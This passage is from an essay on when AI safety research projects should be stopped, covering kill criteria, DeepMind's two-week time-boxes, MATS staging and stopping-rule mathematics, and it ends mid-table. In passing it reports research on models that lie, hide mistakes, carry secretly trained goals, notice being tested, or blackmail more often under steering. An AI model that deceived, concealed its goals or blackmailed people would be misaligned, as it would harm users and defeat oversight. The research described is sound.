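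The work of von Klinski and colleagues shows why the February entry should trigger a review. In one of their tests, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, apparently because they had learned to detect obedience. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. It separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly on that test, and scored 0.976 on the character answers that other probes had failed on. A rule that ended all work on probes after the first failure would have prevented this fairly simple fix.

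In a similar example from NinjaOne, a team building a feature to match customers' software to known vulnerabilities set a condition of 90% confidence in the matches. When time ran out, confidence had reached 80%. The team kept the 90% target and switched to a method that combined conventional code with language models. Lowering the target to 80% would have been easier but would have made the original condition pointless.

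A team can set its first criterion for something it already understands, such as reproducing a published result, and set later thresholds after a pilot study, as long as it sets each one before seeing the relevant results. This addresses the common objection that teams write these criteria when they know least about the project. That lack of knowledge is still a good reason to distrust a precise threshold, and Product on Purpose warns that an exact number can make a guess look like a rule.

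Stopping conditions are harder to set for bold projects, which may look bad for years before they succeed. Duke accepts that some successful companies had to persist for a long time, but argues that this doesn't mean persistence caused their success. She recommends looking for leading indicators. A new salesperson might need six months to close a deal, but should be attracting more potential customers after one month. Similarly, an ambitious method for reading a model's plans could be far worse than the baseline after three months and still predict one simple choice better than chance. If the team can't name anything that should be visible early, a performance threshold would mostly measure how young the idea is. A review on a set date suits such a project better, though it also makes a bad project easier to continue.

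### When a criterion may change

Teams sometimes have good reasons to revise a criterion. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code that set the alarm threshold for a published probe. The probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but it caught 73.2% after they corrected the error. A team that had promised to match the 96% would have been aiming for a figure that came from a coding error. They also examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so a good lie detector could fail a test built on such models.

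A faulty measurement therefore justifies revising the criterion, and so does a change in the baseline. If a better judge model comes out in March, the probe has to beat that one, even though that makes the criterion stricter. A disappointing score alone doesn't justify a revision, and neither does finding that the probe does well on one category of question. That finding could justify a new project with its own criterion and fresh test answers.

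The hard cases arise when a team finds a real fault only because it disliked the result. People look for errors more carefully after a failure than after a success, so even honest corrections tend to favour the project. The pair should ask whether they would have made the same change if the probe had passed. Before running the test again, they should write down the change and the reason for it, get the outside reader's agreement, and rescore the baseline as well as the probe. They should keep the old criterion and its result on the sheet so anyone can see how often the threshold has moved and in which direction.

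## Time limits, checkpoints and staged commitment

A team can only write a kill criterion if it knows what result to look for. Researchers who are exploring, say by reading a new model's transcripts, often can't name that result in advance. They can still decide beforehand how long to look by setting a time-box, a fixed period of work that ends with a decision.

### Google DeepMind's two-week limit

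In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the procedure it recommends for curiosity-driven projects. Researchers start in a setting that looks useful from several points of view, so they have a good chance of finding something important even if their first idea is wrong. Examples include models that reason at length before answering, and real cases of models deceiving people. The team excludes tiny models and models deliberately trained to misbehave, because findings there may not carry over to the most capable models.

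The researchers then follow their curiosity for a limited time without thinking about proxy tasks. They aim to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drop it if they see no sign of progress. At least every few days, they stop to ask what the main idea is, which lines of work look promising, and whether they are stuck on a tangent.

When the time is up, the team looks for a proxy task that shows their insight is real, ideally with help from someone outside the project. They can choose the task afterwards to suit what they found. It may be as simple as predicting the effect of a certain change, but the prediction shouldn't be purely about the interpretability tool. Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature seems to represent awareness of being tested. The team would be more convinced if steering with a pattern taken from test-related prompts made the model blackmail people more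 often. They learned the value of such tests from their own work on sparse autoencoders, which they later scaled back.

Researchers who can't find a proxy task should move on. If they want to continue anyway, the team recommends at most one extension, also with a time limit. An appendix to the post is less strict. Readers can treat the two weeks as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see progress, as long as they decide to continue consciously.

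In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda suggests that moving on can mean trying either a different approach to the same problem or something else entirely. A team could spend three months on one hard problem by making six separate two-week attempts. The two-week limit applies to the method, and the team decides separately about the direction.

If several rounds produce no validated finding, the DeepMind team suggests switching to a project that starts from a proxy task. In one such project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in all of its training data, without changing the data. They kept that goal but tried several methods and candidate datasets before one worked.

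Newer researchers may do better with a mixture of the two, in which they pick a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and then reconsider it. The team did this when it searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour and signs of evaluation awareness. It says the work was much less productive before it had a proxy task.

### Two projects that found their proxy task afterwards

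The post illustrates the procedure with two projects from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version from before that training. At each word of the reasoning model's text, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

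D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x))

In one common form of the comparison, p(x) is the probability the reasoning model gives the next word x, and q(x) is the base model's probability for the same word. Suppose the only choice is between "Wait" and some other word. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 50% chance and the base model gives it 45%, D is about 0.005. If the base model gives it 1%, D is about 1.6.

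The large differences were rare. Most were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its reasoning. When Venhoff and Arcuschin had the base model continue from "Wait", it was decent at backtracking. So they guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at picking when to do it.

They tested this by building a hybrid. The base model wrote the text, and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack, signalling this by steering the base model's activations. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The proxy task then became to recover as much of that performance as possible while using the reasoning model as little as possible. The pair could hardly have thought of this task before noticing the importance of "Wait".

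The other project began as a study of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. While using sparse autoencoders, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across entries that seemed to be active only when the text named a person or thing the model had learned facts about. Others showed the reverse pattern. They hypothesised that models internally represent whether they recognise an entity.

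Steering with these entries supported the hypothesis. The researchers could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The DeepMind team admits that many patterns would disturb a model enough to change how often it says "I don't know", but found this result more convincing because the search that picked out the entries didn't refer to refusing to answer.

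The team calls both accounts stylised and doesn't say how long either project took. The accounts show how exploration can lead to a proxy task, but they aren't evidence that two weeks is enough.

### The case for a looser limit

The same post describes a project that took longer. Jack Lindsey leads a five-person team at Anthropic that tends to pick an interesting question and try things until it understands what is going on. One of his MATS projects, led by Christina Lu, started with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays when it talks to users. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal.

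Eventually the researchers looked at the first principal component, the single direction along which a set of activations varies most, and it seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They could then test whether keeping this value high would make the model resist jailbreaks better and flatter users less, without losing any of its abilities. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had tried to think of proxy tasks at the start. A two-week limit with a two-week extension might also have ended it too soon.

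Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. His team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why. Several steering patterns completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't make it blackmail anyone. A team aiming only to stop the mentions could have picked any of them and missed the more interesting result.

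The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group has good reasons to relax the limits. The group is often among the first to study the internals of a new frontier model and can see private training data, so it has a high chance of finding something. It also has strong research taste, the ability to tell which leads are worth following. The team doesn't expect many of its readers to be in this position. That seems fair, though we can't tell from one successful project how many similar ones explored for two months and found nothing.

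The disagreement depends largely on how often a good idea shows promise within two weeks. Suppose 15% of a team's ideas are good, a good idea always succeeds after 26 weeks, and there are plenty of similar ideas to try. Without a trial period, the team spends 26/0.15 ≈ 173 weeks per success. Now suppose it gives each idea two weeks and continues only if the idea shows promise, as 30% of the bad ideas also do.

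| Good ideas that show signs of life | Average weeks per idea | Chance of success per idea | Weeks per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial period | 26 | 15% | 173 |
| 90% | 11.4 | 13.5% | 84 |
| 70% | 10.6 | 10.5% | 101 |
| 30% | 9.2 | 4.5% | 204 |

The trial is worthwhile even if it rejects three in ten good ideas. It makes things worse only when good ideas look almost as bad as the others at two weeks, and with these numbers the break-even point is about 36%. A team that expects its best ideas to look unpromising at first therefore needs a longer time-box.

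Some researchers object that the biggest scientific breakthroughs come from undirected curiosity and that short time-boxes sacrifice them. The DeepMind team says this might be true and that its own members disagree about it. The team would like part of the field to keep following undirected curiosity, but thinks many researchers tend to persist too long.

### Choosing the length

The DeepMind team says the right length depends on factors such as how expensive experiments are, how long they run and how many people are on the project. It gives no formula, but a project team can make a reasonable estimate by counting rounds. A round is the time needed to run a set of experiments in parallel, read the results and decide what to try next.

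length = set-up + rounds × time per round + review

Suppose two researchers want to know why some kinds of fine-tuning lead a model to hide its mistakes. In each round, they start four overnight fine-tuning runs in the afternoon and spend most of the next day reading the outputs, so a round takes two working days. They want five rounds to explore and one to test a prediction. With two days for setup and one for the review, the time-box is 2 + 6 × 2 + 1 = 15 working days, or three weeks.

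| Working days | Work | Checkpoint at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Set up the code and reproduce a known result | If this fails, fix it before starting the clock |
| 3–6 | Rounds 1 and 2 | Is there a big idea yet? Which thread looks best? |
| 7–10 | Rounds 3 and 4 | Drop the weakest threads |
| 11–12 | Round 5 | Write down one prediction about the model's behaviour |
| 13–14 | Round 6: test the prediction | Record the result |
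| 15 | Review with someone outside the project | Continue, change approach or stop |

They also agree that any extension will last for three more rounds at most, which is six working days.

The 24 runs cost $3,600. MATS gives each autumn 2026 fellow $8,000 a month for computing, so a pair there would have about $11,000 for three weeks, which is more than enough. With a larger model at $1,500 a run, the same plan would cost $36,000. The pair could explore on the smaller model and use the larger one only for the last round, bringing the total to $9,000. But what they learn from the smaller model might not be true of the larger one.

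One person working alone might need two days to read each set of outputs. Each round would then take three days, and the time-box would be 21 days. But a third researcher wouldn't make the overnight runs any faster, and if the project found nothing, the group would have lost nine person-weeks instead of six. It is often better for one or two people to explore first and for others to join once there is something to test.

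If the pair could answer their question by sending prompts to a chatbot, a round might take an hour. Six rounds would then take a day or two, so a three-week limit would be far too long. By contrast, the DeepMind team accepts that work on new model architectures needs longer time-boxes because results take longer.

### How often to review

The pair in this example check in every few days but decide whether to continue only on day 15. Some experimental evidence supports keeping the check-ins separate from the decision. In *A Behavioral Study on Abandonment Decisions in Multistage Projects* (Long, Nasiry and Wu, 2020), people managed an imaginary project in an online game. Players in one condition reviewed the project at every stage, while those in the other had a limited number of reviews and chose when to use them.

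As in earlier research, players tended to abandon projects too late, though some stopped too early. When reviews were limited, they were less likely to continue a project they should have abandoned. They were more likely to quit after seeing the project's value fall, and they quit more often near the middle of a project than near the beginning or end.

Long and colleagues could explain the decisions well with a model that combines sunk cost bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and a reference point that shifts as the player gets used to the project's current value. The shifting reference point may partly explain why frequent reviews delay quitting. If a project's value drops from 100 to 40 in six small steps, someone who watches every step can get used to each one, while someone who looks only at the end sees a drop of 60.

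In the Wisconsin School of Business' *For Project Managers, Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions* (2018), Long concludes from this study that managers might do well to limit reviews. The paper itself claims only that more frequent reviews "need not lead to better project performance". In the game, one person managed one project, and a review revealed how the project was doing. When researchers discuss their work, they also find bugs and think of new experiments, so it would be a mistake to cancel a weekly meeting because of this study. The study is a better argument against asking at every meeting whether the project should continue.

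Players were also more inclined to ask for another review after bad news than after good news. If researchers behave similarly, they will want extensions mostly when a time-box has gone badly, which is a good reason to agree on the limit beforehand.

### Committing in stages

Fellowships use time limits on a larger scale and decide at the end of each stage who continues to the next. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks, and the one that began on 28 September lasts 10. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at the end.

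Some mentors add a trial period at the start. Fellows who join the group of Anthropic mentors hear project pitches, then get about a week to de-risk and try out projects before saying which they prefer. They start on their assigned projects in the second week.

Nanda's part of MATS has more stages than most. In *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), he announced a five-week exploration phase for about 32 people, some of whom he would choose for the full programme. He described the same structure in more detail for the previous round in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*.

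| Stage | Length | People | What decides who goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 12 to 20 hours on a research problem | All applicants | The write-up |
| Exploration | 5 weeks, ending in a two-week sprint in pairs | About 32 | Mostly the sprint project |
| Research | 12 weeks | About 8 | See below |
| Extension | 3 to 12 months, optional | Some of the 8 | |

Putting all 32 people through the research phase would take 384 person-weeks, while putting eight through takes 96. But this gate selects people as well as projects, and places are limited, so rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher's idea was bad. In an earlier cohort, Nanda helped eight to ten of the people who weren't selected write papers based on their sprint projects.

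MATS (2026) decides who gets an extension based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's two milestones. About 75% of fellows continue, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives an acceptance rate of about 80% among those who apply. If both figures describe the same cohorts, around 94% of fellows apply, so few decide for themselves that their project should end. The extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS, so most of the commitment comes after this decision.

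*Midterm Review* (2026), a theoretical paper about managers who can't observe how hard somebody is working, describes a trade-off in the timing of reviews. A later review has more results to go on, but leaves less future work with which to reward good performance. The same trade-off applies to judging an idea. A review in week 11 of a 12-week project would be well informed but nearly useless, unless another six months of work depended on it. Funders can also use a review before the next phase to respond to changes in the field, as the British research agency ARIA did when it cancelled a planned phase of one programme.

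A mentor who has met a fellow every week for three months may find it hard to say the project should end. In that case, the double-blind reviewers can serve as the quitting coach Duke recommends.

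## How long to go on without a success: the mathematical models

A time-box based on the length of experiments doesn't account for how likely the project is to succeed or what else the researchers could be doing, both of which ought to affect it. Economists have built models that include both. In the simplest, a project either can work or can't, and the only way to find out is to keep trying.

### The basic model

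Suppose a researcher is looking for a way to make a language model reveal a goal that her colleagues have secretly trained into it. She thinks the probability p that the project is feasible, meaning that her approach can work at all, is 40%. If the project is feasible, success arrives at a constant rate λ of one sixth per month, so it takes six months on average. (In the formulas for ordering tasks, λ was a rate of failure.) If the project is infeasible, it never succeeds, but she can't distinguish it from a feasible project that hasn't succeeded yet.

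The chance that a feasible project still has no success after t months is e^(−λt). For an infeasible project, the chance is 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

odds of feasibility after t months = p/(1 − p) × e^(−λt)

The odds are the chance that the project is feasible divided by the chance that it isn't. The researcher starts with odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. After six months without success, the odds fall to 0.25, which is a probability of 20%. After a year, the probability is 8%.

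To decide whether to go on, she needs to know what the next month is worth. If q is the current probability that the project is feasible and R is the value of success, the next month brings in roughly q × λ × R on average. It costs c in running costs, and she gives up g, the net value per month of the best alternative. She should continue while

q × λ × R ≥ c + g

Let R be 12 points, c be zero and g be half a point per month. She should continue while q is at least 0.5/(12/6) = 0.25. A probability of 25% means odds of 0.33, which is half her starting odds. The odds halve every ln(2)/λ months, so she reaches the threshold after 0.693 × 6 ≈ 4.2 months.

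The researcher only needs to consider the next month, because each month without success makes the following one less promising. If the next month of work isn't worth doing, no later month will be either.

Following this rule means abandoning many good projects, because only half of feasible projects succeed within 4.2 months. Out of 100 projects like hers, 20 would succeed in that time, 20 would have succeeded with more time, and 60 could never have succeeded. She is still right to stop all 80 unsuccessful projects, because she can't tell which 20 would have succeeded. A high rate of lost good ideas, such as the one Ganglmair and colleagues estimated for internet standards, is therefore weak evidence that people quit too early.

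The limit is very sensitive to p, though, and few people could say whether p should be 30%, 40% or 50%. If the researcher had started at 30% instead of 40%, she should have stopped after 1.5 months, and if she had started at 50%, after 6.6 months.

### When the alternative is another search

The sensitivity comes partly from treating g as a fixed number. A researcher who drops a project often has nothing else lined up, so g then depends on how long it takes to find another project and how good that one is likely to be. McCardle and colleagues include this search in their model of a firm whose only alternative to its current project is to look for another.

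This calculation is our own simplification, not a formula from their paper. We assume that finding a new project takes s months and that every project has the same p, λ and R. We also assume that there are no running costs and that a success next year is worth as much as one today. The researcher spends at most T months on each project and chooses T to maximize the long-run number of successes per month.

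One cycle of searching and working produces p(1 − e^(−λT)) successes on average. It lasts

s + (1 − p)T + p(1 − e^(−λT))/λ months

because infeasible projects always use up the full T months, while feasible ones often finish earlier. Extending the limit a little adds successes and months in the ratio pλe^(−λT) to 1 − p + pe^(−λT). As long as that ratio is higher than the average number of successes per month, extending the limit raises the average. At the best limit the two are equal. Writing x for λT, this means

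pλe^(−x) / (1 − p + pe^(−x)) = p(1 − e^(−x)) / (s + (1 − p)T + p(1 − e^(−x))/λ)

After cross-multiplying and dividing by p, the term pe^(−x)(1 − e^(−x)) appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing what is left by (1 − p)e^(−x) gives

e^x = 1 + x + λs/(1 − p)

A spreadsheet can solve this for x, and T is x/λ. The reward R has dropped out because every project offers the same one.

The table uses a λ of one sixth per month and a search of one month. For comparison, it includes the limits for a fixed alternative worth half a point per month.

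| Chance that a project is feasible | Limit with the fixed alternative | Limit when searching for a similar project | Chance of feasibility when the search limit runs out | Feasible projects abandoned at the search limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Don't start | 3.3 months | 6% | 58% |
| 40% | 4.2 months | 4.0 months | 26% | 52% |
| 50% | 6.6 months | 4.3 months | 33% | 49% |
| 80% | 14.9 months | 6.4 months | 58% | 35% |

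When the alternative to continuing is to search for another project, the limit grows by only a month as p rises from 10% to 50%. A low p makes the current project less promising, but it does the same to every replacement, so there is less reason to leave. At 80% the limit is noticeably longer because most abandoned projects would have worked.

INSEAD Knowledge reports the same practical conclusion from the full model, that the best stopping time hardly depends on the chance of success when that chance is below about 50%. Researchers can set a fairly accurate limit knowing only how quickly they find new projects and how quickly they usually complete one.

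The limit does depend on those rates. With p at 40%, it rises from 4.0 to 6.4 months if the search takes three months instead of one. With a one-month search, it falls from 4.0 to 2.7 months if feasible projects take three months on average rather than six. Researchers can estimate both numbers from their own records, but only finished projects have completion times, so the average will be too short if they gave up on the slow ones.

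A rough estimate is usually good enough. With p at 40% and a one-month search, doubling the limit from four months to eight reduces long-run successes by about 9%, and halving it to two months reduces them by about 8%. Waiting a full year reduces them by 21%.

The formula also works for a short time-box, if "success" means a first promising result. Suppose 15% of a team's ideas are good, good ideas take three weeks on average to show promise, and finding a new idea takes half a week. The best limit is then about 1.7 weeks, close to the two weeks that Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends. A team whose good ideas took three months to show promise would need a much longer limit.

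This holds only when the next project is likely to be about as good as the current one. A researcher with an unusually good idea, or an attractive offer from another group, should use the basic rule instead and include that alternative in g.

### The value of learning

In the basic model, a success gives the researcher only R. But a success often also shows her what to do next, which makes an uncertain project more attractive.

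Suppose a lab has a standard way of producing test cases worth 1 point per month. A new method would produce 2 points per month if it worked and nothing if it didn't, and a month's trial would settle the matter. Judged by the first month alone, the lab should try it only if it has at least a 50% chance of working. But if the lab will be producing test cases for twelve months, a working method gains it 12 points in total, while a failed trial costs 1. The trial is worthwhile if

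12p ≥ 1 − p

which means a chance of about 8% or more. With only two months left, the lab would need a chance of 33%. Exploring is most valuable early on, when there is still time to use what it reveals.

Economists call problems like this bandit problems, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which to play next. The mathematician John Gittins showed in the 1970s that, under certain conditions, the best policy is to give each option its own score, the Gittins index, and always work on the option with the highest score, without comparing all possible sequences of play. An option's index is the guaranteed payment per period that would be exactly as attractive as working on the option while being free to stop and take the payment later. Because of that freedom, an uncertain option scores above its average immediate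 return.

The Gittins index rule applies only if the researcher works on one option at a time, the others stay exactly as they were in the meantime, and there is no deadline. The indices are also hard to calculate for anything complicated.

A simpler rule is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. In its standard form, each option's score is

average result so far + √(2 × ln(N)/J)

where N is the number of trials on all options together and J is the number on this one. Suppose a team has run 100 trials. Technique A worked in 30% of its 50 trials and technique B in 10% of its 10 trials. A scores 0.30 + 0.43 = 0.73, while B scores 0.10 + 0.96 = 1.06, so the team should try B again. B's bonus shrinks with every trial, and the team will soon return to A if B keeps failing.

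### Choosing between projects

Martin Weitzman's 1979 search rule covers a different case, in which a team can investigate several options but will use only the best one. Economists often describe this as opening boxes.

Suppose two pilot studies cost 5 points each. Pilot A has a 20% chance of finding a method worth 50 points, and pilot B has an 80% chance of finding one worth 20. On its own, A is worth 5 points on average and B is worth 11. But the team should run A first. Weitzman's rule gives each pilot a score z, chosen so that the expected improvement on a result worth z exactly equals the cost:

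- A: 0.2 × (50 − z) = 5, so z = 25
- B: 0.8 × (20 − z) = 5, so z = 13.75

The team starts with the option that has the highest score and stops when its best result so far beats every remaining score. Running A first yields 13.8 points on average, and running B first yields 12.8. If A fails, the team can still run B, and if A succeeds, it doesn't need to. The long shot goes first here because one success is enough, but in a project whose parts must all work, a part that is likely to fail goes first because its failure ends the project before the team works on the rest.

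The rule concerns which option to investigate, so a team can't use it to decide when to give up on a pilot that is dragging on. It also assumes that a good result will still be available after the team has investigated other options.

### Paying in stages

A funder can start a project without promising to finish it. Economists call this a real option, where the first payment buys the right, but not the obligation, to continue.

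Suppose a project costs 30 points, including the value of the researchers' time elsewhere, and has a 30% chance of a result worth 80. The expected value of funding it in full is 0.3 × 80 − 30 = −6 points, so the funder should refuse. Now suppose the first 6 points would pay for a pilot, like the control test for the lie-detecting probe, that 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones pass.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
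|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the pilot | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 | 45% |
| Chance of success after a pass | 0.24/0.45 | 53% |
| Value of continuing after a pass | 0.533 × 80 − 24 | 18.7 points |
| Value of the staged project | 0.45 × 18.7 − 6 | 2.4 points |

The project is now worth starting, although its total cost and its chance of being good are the same as before. If bad projects passed the pilot more than about 44% of the time, the pilot wouldn't be informative enough to justify its cost. The funder also has to be willing to stop if the pilot fails. If it pays for the rest anyway, the project is worth −6 points again.

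Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out how far this argument can go. In their main model, the benefits come only at the end, the researcher pays as she goes, and she can stop at any moment. Her estimate of the final benefit follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the expected cost of finishing is C. She should continue if

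C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

The right-hand side is the average of a quantity Y over the cases where Y is at least μ. Y follows a bell curve with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ.

If finishing costs 10 points and σ is 5, the researcher should continue only if she expects a benefit of at least 7.9 points. If σ is 10, an expected benefit of 3 is enough. If σ is 20, she should continue even with an expected benefit of about −10. A negative benefit means the finished product would be worse than what people already have. She wouldn't finish the project if that estimate held, but continuing gives her a chance of finding out that it is much better than she thought. Roberts and Weitzman showed that the required benefit drops below zero once σ is more than about 1.25 times the cost of finishing.

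This strong result depends on uncertainty falling steadily as the work proceeds. They assumed that when half the cost remains, half the standard deviation also remains, and admitted that little was known about how uncertainty falls in real projects. In an alignment project whose only convincing test comes at the end, the researcher would learn little along the way, so the freedom to stop would be worth much less. High uncertainty is a good reason to fund a first stage only if that stage will reduce it.

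### What engineers and laboratories did

Ganglmair and colleagues fitted a version of the basic model to 14,444 proposals for internet standards, counting revisions instead of months. Success meant a breakthrough, which they interpreted as the engineers reaching a consensus that led to publication. Their main estimate was that 59% of the ideas were good. A good idea had a 17% chance of a breakthrough with each revision. A team that had made five revisions without a breakthrough should therefore have lowered its estimate of the chance that its idea was good from 59% to 36%.

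Teams abandoned almost 40% of proposals without revising them once. Among proposals that reached a fifth version, the chance of abandonment at each step fell below 10%. A growing share of the surviving proposals had probably reached consensus already, and their teams were only polishing them, which would explain why abandonment fell even though teams should become more pessimistic with time. The estimated burden of another revision also fell as proposals aged, which the researchers took to mean that switching to a new project became less attractive.

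Estimates of the share of good ideas ranged from 32% to 75%, and estimates of the chance of a breakthrough per revision from 10% to 35%, depending on the assumptions and sample. Since researchers can't estimate p precisely with data on thousands of projects, a team can't do so for one.

Experienced teams found out sooner whether their idea was good, but larger teams didn't. Teams also found out sooner when people discussed their proposal more by email. In one version of the model, the chance of a breakthrough per revision was 15% for the least discussed quarter of proposals and 29–34% for the others. Outside feedback may have helped, or promising proposals may have attracted more emails.

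Ganglmair and colleagues then simulated teams that misjudged their chances. Overconfident teams lost much more than pessimistic ones, and the 40% project shows why. With the right limit, the researcher's project is worth 0.55 points more than the alternative, so that is all she loses if she is too pessimistic to start. If she believes that p is 70%, she carries on for 11.7 months and ends up 0.42 points worse off than if she had never started. This comparison counts only the team's own gains, but other people also lose when a team drops an idea that they could have built on.

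The same simulations compared a subsidy for each revision with a prize for publication. The subsidy produced more results for the same budget, but it also paid teams to keep revising bad ideas and to polish good ones for too long. After subtracting the value of the teams' time, small prizes did better, because a prize becomes less tempting as a team loses hope, while the subsidy stays the same in every round. In the 2025 published version, Ganglmair and colleagues conclude that the better policy depends on how much other people benefit from the research.

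Biologists facing a choice among thousands of projects seem to have explored a lot. Zhuo (2022), in *Exploit or Explore?*, studied laboratories that received $1.3 billion from the US National Institutes of Health to work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The laboratories ran 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, and 98% of the trials failed. They tried 71% of the proteins only once and fewer than 4% more than ten times.

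A rule much like UCB, with an added preference for recent projects, described the four largest laboratories' choices better than the other rules tested. In a later version of the paper, *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, Zhuo used the rule to predict choices that hadn't gone into fitting it. The rule gave a probability of 73–87% to trials that the laboratories ran, and less than 1% to others. The laboratories behaved roughly as if they calculated UCB-like scores, though they may not have done so.

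In the 2022 simulations, laboratories that never explored would have produced 51% fewer structures. Zhuo later estimated that one large laboratory could have increased its total reward by up to 28% by exploring for a while and then committing to the best options. At other laboratories, no rule in the comparison would have done better than the one they seemed to be using.

Alignment researchers should be careful about copying these laboratories. The biologists had nearly a million trials, enough to train statistical models to predict which proteins were promising, while an alignment team might finish three projects in a year. Zhuo also assumes that a trial stops only when it fails, so the study shows how laboratories chose what to try next but gives little evidence about when they should have abandoned a trial partway through.

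### Where research differs from the models

The basic model ignores partial progress, which real projects usually show. Suppose the researcher's project has two steps, and only a feasible project can get past the first. If the project is feasible, each step takes three months on average. After four months without completing the first step, the chance that the project is feasible has fallen from 40% to 15%. If she has completed it, the project is feasible. The basic model would put the chance at 25% in both cases. In practice some infeasible projects also get past early steps, so the contrast is rarely this sharp, but a researcher should still prefer such evidence to elapsed time.

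Projects can also produce clear signs of failure, such as a counterexample, and the absence of such signs is then encouraging. If infeasible projects in the basic example produce such signs at a rate of one twelfth per month, the odds of feasibility fall half as fast and the limit doubles from 4.2 to 8.3 months. McCardle and colleagues likewise found that the best stopping time increases with the rate at which failures are revealed. A team that tries to break its own method can therefore justify working on it for longer if the method survives.

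Researchers rarely know λ. Suppose a feasible project is equally likely to be a fast one that takes three months on average or a slow one that takes twelve. With the same p, R and g as before, the researcher should stop after about 3.4 months. At that point, the project still has a 26% chance of being feasible, but if it is feasible, it has a 70% chance of being slow.

She may not be able to settle on a probability for p. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (2022) analyses people who consider a range of starting beliefs and plan for the worst one while gathering information before an irreversible decision. When their uncertainty is modest, they tend to gather information for too long compared with someone who holds a single belief. When it is high, they may stop too early. Caution about an unknown p can therefore lead a researcher to spend either too much or too little time gathering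 information.

Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study a version of the feasibility model in which results arrive some time after the work that produced them. If a researcher's experiments take a month to produce results, after four months she has seen the outcome of only three months' work. Her estimate should be 29% instead of 25%, because she doesn't yet know whether the last month's work succeeded.

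R and g also change during a project. If success loses about 5% of its value each month because other groups are catching up, the limit in the basic example falls from 4.2 months to about 2.9. The basic model leaves out postponing a project until more capable AI models arrive, since λ stays constant and the researcher can only continue or leave.

Leaving may not be permanent either. In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) consider someone with a deadline who can work on her first idea or look for an alternative, which she would then need time to turn into a solution. If she is optimistic about her first idea and has plenty of time, the best plan can be to try it, leave it to search for an alternative, and go back to it if the search takes too long. By then she would have too little time to develop a new idea, but the old one could still succeed at any moment.

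Gittins's result doesn't apply here, because the value of searching falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the researcher does. Carnehl and Schneider show that returning to an abandoned idea makes sense only if there is a deadline, the alternative needs further work, and effort is costly. If any of these conditions is missing, a researcher should switch ideas at most once. A 12-week fellowship meets all three, so a fellow who returns to her original idea in week nine may be acting sensibly. They also found that greater confidence in the first idea can lower the overall chance of success, because it delays the search for alternatives. A tighter deadline can help by making the researcher start that search earlier.

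## Telling a bug or weak tuning from a failed method

In the basic model of feasibility, each month without success counts as evidence against a project, which is right only if a sound method had a fair chance of succeeding that month. If the code has a bug, a sound method fails just as a hopeless one does, so the failure should barely change the team's estimate of feasibility.

Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) shows how long a bug can look like a failed method. Rahtz was rebuilding a 2017 system from OpenAI and DeepMind that trains an AI agent on human feedback. A network called the reward predictor learns which behaviour people prefer from pairs of video clips, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward.

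He planned to spend three months on this as a side project, which he thought was a pessimistic estimate, but it took about eight. Other commitments caused some of the delay, and so did debugging. Getting the system to work in one supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. He spent about $850 on computing.

At first, no training run succeeded, and for a couple of months Rahtz couldn't see why. He had made mistakes in normalising (rescaling to a standard range) both the rewards and the pixels. The reward predictor's accuracy looked fine, so he had no reason to suspect its inputs. He got a clue when feeding in the difference between successive frames helped far more than he could explain. Subtracting one frame from the next blanks out the background, which suggested a problem with the normalisation.

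Another bug had the opposite effect. Rahtz used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but didn't switch off the same parts for both clips in a pair. When he fixed this, training stopped working, although the predictor's accuracy looked the same. So a system that trains well can still contain a bug, and fixing a bug can make the results worse.

Rahtz at least knew that other people had made the method work. A researcher with a new idea doesn't know that it can work, and might reasonably give up after two months of unexplained failure.

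### A sequence of checks

When each run took ten hours, Rahtz wasted a lot of time testing the first explanation that came to mind. He made faster progress once he listed the possible causes and picked the run that would best tell them apart. The checks below distinguish between the most common causes. The first few take hours and the last two can multiply the computing bill, so it makes sense to do them in order.

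| Check | Outcome that calls for a change | Outcome that leads to the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known result | The score is far off: suspect the code or the published description | The score matches: the shared code probably works |
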